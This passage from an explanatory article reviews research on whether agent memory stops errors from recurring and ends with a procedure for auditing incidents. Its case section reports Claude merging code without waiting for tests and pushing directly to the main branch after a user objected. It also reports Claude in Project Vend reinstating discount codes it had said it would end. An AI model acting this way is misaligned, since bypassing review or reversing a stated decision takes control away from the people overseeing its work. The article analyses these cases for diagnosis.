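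| Claw-Eval (40) | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| All (185) | 9.7 | 18.9 |

With Self-Direction, the number of tasks the agent solved in all three encounters rose from 18 to 35. Of the 17 additional tasks, 13 were in GAIA and only one was in Terminal-Bench. The agent still failed at least one encounter on four in five tasks.

Self-Direction's advantage over plain retrying came more from retaining corrections than from making more of them. The published percentages imply that plain retrying solved 42 tasks at the first encounter and Self-Direction solved 52. Of the tasks each method solved at first, plain retrying solved 43 per cent again in both later encounters, compared with 67 per cent for Self-Direction.

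These figures don't measure how often errors recur, for two reasons. Each encounter allowed up to two full attempts, so the agent could repeat its mistake, try again and still get credit. And an agent that fails the same task again may have made a different mistake. In ordinary operation, Self-Direction sends every task to the unchanged model first and loads an adapter only after that attempt fails, so it can speed up the repair but can't prevent the first repeat.

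Kansal and colleagues compared adapters with written lessons on GAIA, where the agent had failed 101 of 165 tasks. Self-Direction, the adapter method, recovered 27.7 per cent of those failures, while a skills file, in which the agent collected its lessons as text, recovered 18.1 per cent. Placing each written reflection in the context gave an overall success rate 10.3 percentage points lower than training it into the weights.

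Part of this advantage comes from extra attempts. Seven of Self-Direction's 28 recoveries came from a final attempt with the adapter unloaded. Two more attempts with no lesson recovered 18 failures, about as many as the skills file did. These comparisons also cover a single recovery of each task, not three encounters, so they do not show whether a mistake is less likely to return when the lesson is in an adapter than in a file.

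### Repairing one task without improving on others

An agent can stop making an error on the task where it learned the lesson and still make it on other tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested agents that wrote lessons only from tasks they failed. Each agent started with an empty memory and worked through tasks that the same model had already failed three times. It never saw the right answers or the grader's verdicts.

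The study covered ten models and four environments: household tasks, customer service, websites and online shopping. It stored lessons in three ways: with ReasoningBank, with a system that edits skill files, and with one that edits the software around the model.

After each update, the agents retried the failed task once with the new lesson. They solved some of these tasks on the retry, but their success on new tasks rose little and sometimes fell. Extending the household stream to 800 tasks made no difference.

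Some of the recoveries may have been luck, as with any rerun of failed tasks, but luck does not explain the lack of improvement on new tasks.

Zhao and colleagues read the lessons alongside the runs they came from and found that many were wrong. For Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank on the household tasks, 46.5 per cent of updates misidentified the cause of the failure, and 41.3 per cent credited something that had contributed to it. Some did both. One lesson lost the condition under which it applied, so advice to go back before starting a new search became a rule to always go back from a results page.

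Correct lessons did not solve the problem either. The researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand and tested five combinations of model, storage method and environment. The agents recovered slightly more of the original tasks in all five, but in four their final success on new tasks was no better than without lessons. The correct lessons were still tied to the steps of the tasks they came from.

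Lessons from successful runs carried over much better, while showing the agents the grader's feedback helped only a little. So it may help to store the run that finally worked along with the failure. Experimenters should also report separate recurrence rates for the original task and for new tasks where the lesson applies.

### Recorded failures that do not produce avoidance

An agent can't undo some errors, such as sending a private file to the wrong person, by doing better on a second try. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores only the first response.

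In one part of the benchmark, a model sees a cue paired with a bad result, such as a tool that fails whenever a certain keyword appears. After two unrelated turns, the cue returns without a reminder, and a judge model scores whether the model's first action avoids the problem. The 17 models averaged 17.6 per cent on items where they had to hold back from their usual behaviour, but 75.0 per cent on items where they had to adopt a preference. Five doctoral students got every item right.

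The models did not act on the earlier bad result even though it was still in the context. Each test fits in a single conversation of about 500 tokens, so retrieval can't explain these failures. However, the tests have no matched version without the bad result, so the gap may partly reflect what the models tend to do anyway. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

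Qin and colleagues then tested three agents with added memory. All three did better on this part of the benchmark than the models they were built on, but two, MemAgent and MemGPT, still scored only 22 and 25 per cent. The researchers conclude that recording past failures is not enough to make an agent avoid them reliably. In a further test, they stored the key information in Mem0 by hand, but the gains were still uneven across models and types of task.

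### When memory causes the repetition

Memory can also be the reason an error returns. As Xiong and colleagues found, agents copy mistakes from records of similar past tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a longer loop that they call error reproduction:

1. A wrong lesson leads the agent to take a wrong action.
2. The agent stores a record of that run.
3. It later writes a new lesson from the record, and the new lesson contains the same error.

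Deleting the first lesson does not break the loop, because the record is still in the store.

The researchers' alternative keeps only raw records and their outcomes. For each new task, the system either shows the agent similar records or writes temporary guidance from them, then discards the guidance afterwards. They compared this with other designs on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments. Three models each went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks before the final test. The table averages the nine combinations of model and benchmark:

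| What the agent keeps | Success, % |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6 |
| Raw records | 53.5 |
| Distilled lessons | 49.0 |
| Raw records and lessons | 49.3 |
| Raw records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9 |

Despite the paper's title, agents did better on average with every memory design than with no memory. But agents that kept both records and lessons scored 4.2 points lower than agents that kept only records. When Wang and colleagues changed their system to save its guidance, success fell by 3.3 to 28.0 points in all four settings they tried.

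This is good evidence against saving every lesson, but it does not show that errors passed from one lesson to the next. To check, Wang and colleagues flagged each lesson whose presence was associated with a success rate at least five points lower. In most of the six settings, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But this could happen without any shared error if the system retrieves some lessons mainly for hard tasks, and they present the result only as an association.

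The researchers also gave an agent deliberately wrong skills on 30 tasks involving everyday apps. It succeeded on 23 per cent of tasks with no skills, 40 per cent with useful skills and 20 per cent with wrong ones, which is one task fewer than with no skills.

Planting an error would test the loop more directly. The experimenter would add a wrong lesson to the agent's memory, let the agent work through a series of tasks, and then make two copies of the memory. The experimenter would delete the wrong lesson and any lessons derived from it from both copies, but would delete the records of runs that used those lessons from only one. If the error recurs more often with the copy that kept the records, the records contribute to its recurrence.

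### Lessons that deteriorate through rewriting

Even a correct lesson can become useless if the agent keeps rewriting it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with 19 ARC puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53 per cent of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract says that it failed on 54 per cent, but the results in the body put the failures at about 46.)

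When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. The solutions were the same, so the damage came from how the model updated its lessons.

Choosing puzzles the model had already solved could exaggerate the drop, because some of those successes may have been luck. A larger test with ten runs is more convincing. On 33 puzzles the model could solve at least some of the time, it averaged 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after one round of updates and 38.5 per cent after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall of nearly 17 points between the first and tenth rounds, since the model had a memory in both.

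In another test, Zhang and colleagues let coding agents inspect, revise and delete their own memories over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory, % | Highest score with memory, % | After 400 steps, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Some of each decline is probably due to chance, because the highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one. Comparing the final scores with the no-memory scores avoids this problem. Two agents ended 10 points below their no-memory scores, one ended level, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above.

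Zhang's web summary of the study, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, includes some of the damaged lessons. One came from puzzles in which the solver recolours the largest object. The first version mentioned maximum size, but by the fiftieth the lesson was to find the maximum of an unspecified numeric attribute. Another, from ScienceWorld, recommended a heat source for changing a substance's state, although some of those tasks require cooling.

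Keeping the raw records limits this damage. When the agents could choose between keeping records and summarising them, they mostly kept the records and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise everything. If an old error returns after a long quiet period, the developer should compare the current lesson with its earlier versions, so the system needs to keep those versions.

### Three cases from use

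Accounts of real projects often describe an agent as having "ignored" its memory. That claim requires evidence that a relevant lesson was recorded before the agent repeated the error, and that the agent had loaded it.

In *Memory Isn't Learning*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes building an app with Claude, which could save notes between sessions. The project also had a rules file, CLAUDE.md, that grew to more than 500 lines. One feature checked every minute whether a concert had started, but it misread the dates from the database and did nothing. The day after the fix, Claude wrote a similar feature with the same fault and undid the fix in the same change. The next fix left one of the two features broken for days.

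Meiklejohn then added a rule to verify how code behaves when it runs. In the post's sequence, the rule came after Claude had copied the fault and after the incomplete fix. The post mentions no earlier lesson about the date format, so these repeats are evidence that nobody recorded the lesson in time.

In the second case, from the same project, three fixes made during the first emergency went straight to the main branch (the shared version of the code) without review or automated tests. Claude saved no note about this. Days later, it merged a change without waiting for the tests, apologised when Meiklejohn objected, and then pushed another change directly to main. It saved a note against doing so only after a second objection.

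Elsewhere in the post, Meiklejohn writes as if Claude had saved that note and then violated it in the same session, but in the detailed account the note comes last. Claude did have the first objection in its context when it pushed to main, so it failed to act on a correction within the session rather than failing to use persistent memory.

Meiklejohn writes that Claude's memory prevented zero mistakes. The post can't establish this, because a session in which a note prevents an error looks like any other successful session. Meiklejohn also writes that Claude kept finding new mistakes that the existing rules did not cover, which is what one would expect if some of the rules were working.

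The third case is Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office store for about a month and had a tool for keeping notes. An employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic does not report whether Claude wrote the decision down or reread it. Claude may have lost track of the decision, or it may have known about it and given in to customers who kept asking.

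Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) follow-up reports that discounts fell by about 80 per cent after a second agent became Claude's manager. The shop also got newer models, better tools and revised instructions during this phase, and staff grew tired of asking for deals, so the fall can't be attributed to any one change.

A recurrence rate that counts only discounts also overstates the improvement, because the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop revenue in other ways. The definition of an error should therefore include its likely substitutes.

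| Case | Did a lesson exist before the repeat? | Did the agent load it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied date fault | The post mentions none | No known lesson to load |
| Direct push to main | No saved note, only an objection in the same session | The objection was in the context |
| Return of discount codes | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the three accounts shows that an agent loaded a saved lesson and then didn't follow it. A case with complete logs could show this and identify the stage that failed. But no collection of such cases can give a recurrence rate, because people write about the errors that came back and can't notice the ones the memory prevented.

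### How to audit an incident

An audit should start soon after the error recurs, before the agent rewrites its notes or the system deletes its logs. The example here is the direct push to main.

1. **Define the error.** Write down the wrong action and the last moment at which the agent could have chosen differently. In the example, that is just before the push command.
2. **Find the record.** Recover the memory as it was at that moment, from backups or version history. The current files may include a note that the agent wrote after the incident. Check that the lesson names the action and the situation, and compare it with any earlier versions.
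3. **Check that it was loaded.** Search the exact text that the model received.
4. **Replay the decision with and without the lesson.** Restore the project and the conversation in a sandbox, from a point before the agent read its memory. Use the same model version, and replace the lesson with a placebo in half the runs. If the agent never loaded the lesson, put it in the context by hand to see whether it would have helped.
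5. **Name the cause.** Use the first row of the table below that fits the evidence.

The replay figures are invented and assume 50 runs with the placebo and 50 with the lesson.

| Finding | Cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson existed before the repeat | The agent did not record it | When and how the agent writes lessons |
| A clear lesson became vague or disappeared | Rewriting or deletion damaged it | Keep the original record and restore the lesson |
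| The lesson was in the store but not in the context | Retrieval or delivery failed | The search, or load the lesson in every session |
| 30 pushes with the placebo, 29 with the lesson | The lesson has no detectable effect | Its wording, or the moment at which the agent sees it |
| 30 pushes with the placebo, 6 with the lesson | The lesson works, but not every time | Add a check outside the model |
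| 6 pushes with the placebo, 30 with the lesson | The lesson causes the error | Delete it, then check the records and lessons that came from it |

A single replay is not enough to show that an incident was a fluke or that a repair worked. An agent that pushes to main in 6 of 50 runs will behave correctly in 88 per cent of single replays.

When the lesson works most of the time, rewriting it may bring little further improvement. A repository can instead be set to reject direct pushes, so the agent doesn't need to remember the rule. Similarly, Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes in the shop was to make Claude check prices and delivery times before answering a product request.

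If the auditor can't recreate the situation, the audit ends at the third step. If the logs are also missing, the auditor should record the cause as unknown rather than conclude that the agent ignored its memory.

After a repair, the auditor should repeat the replay and report the number of runs without the error. If the error does not recur in n independent runs, its recurrence rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. After fifty clean runs, the rate could therefore still be up to about 6 per cent, and showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs.
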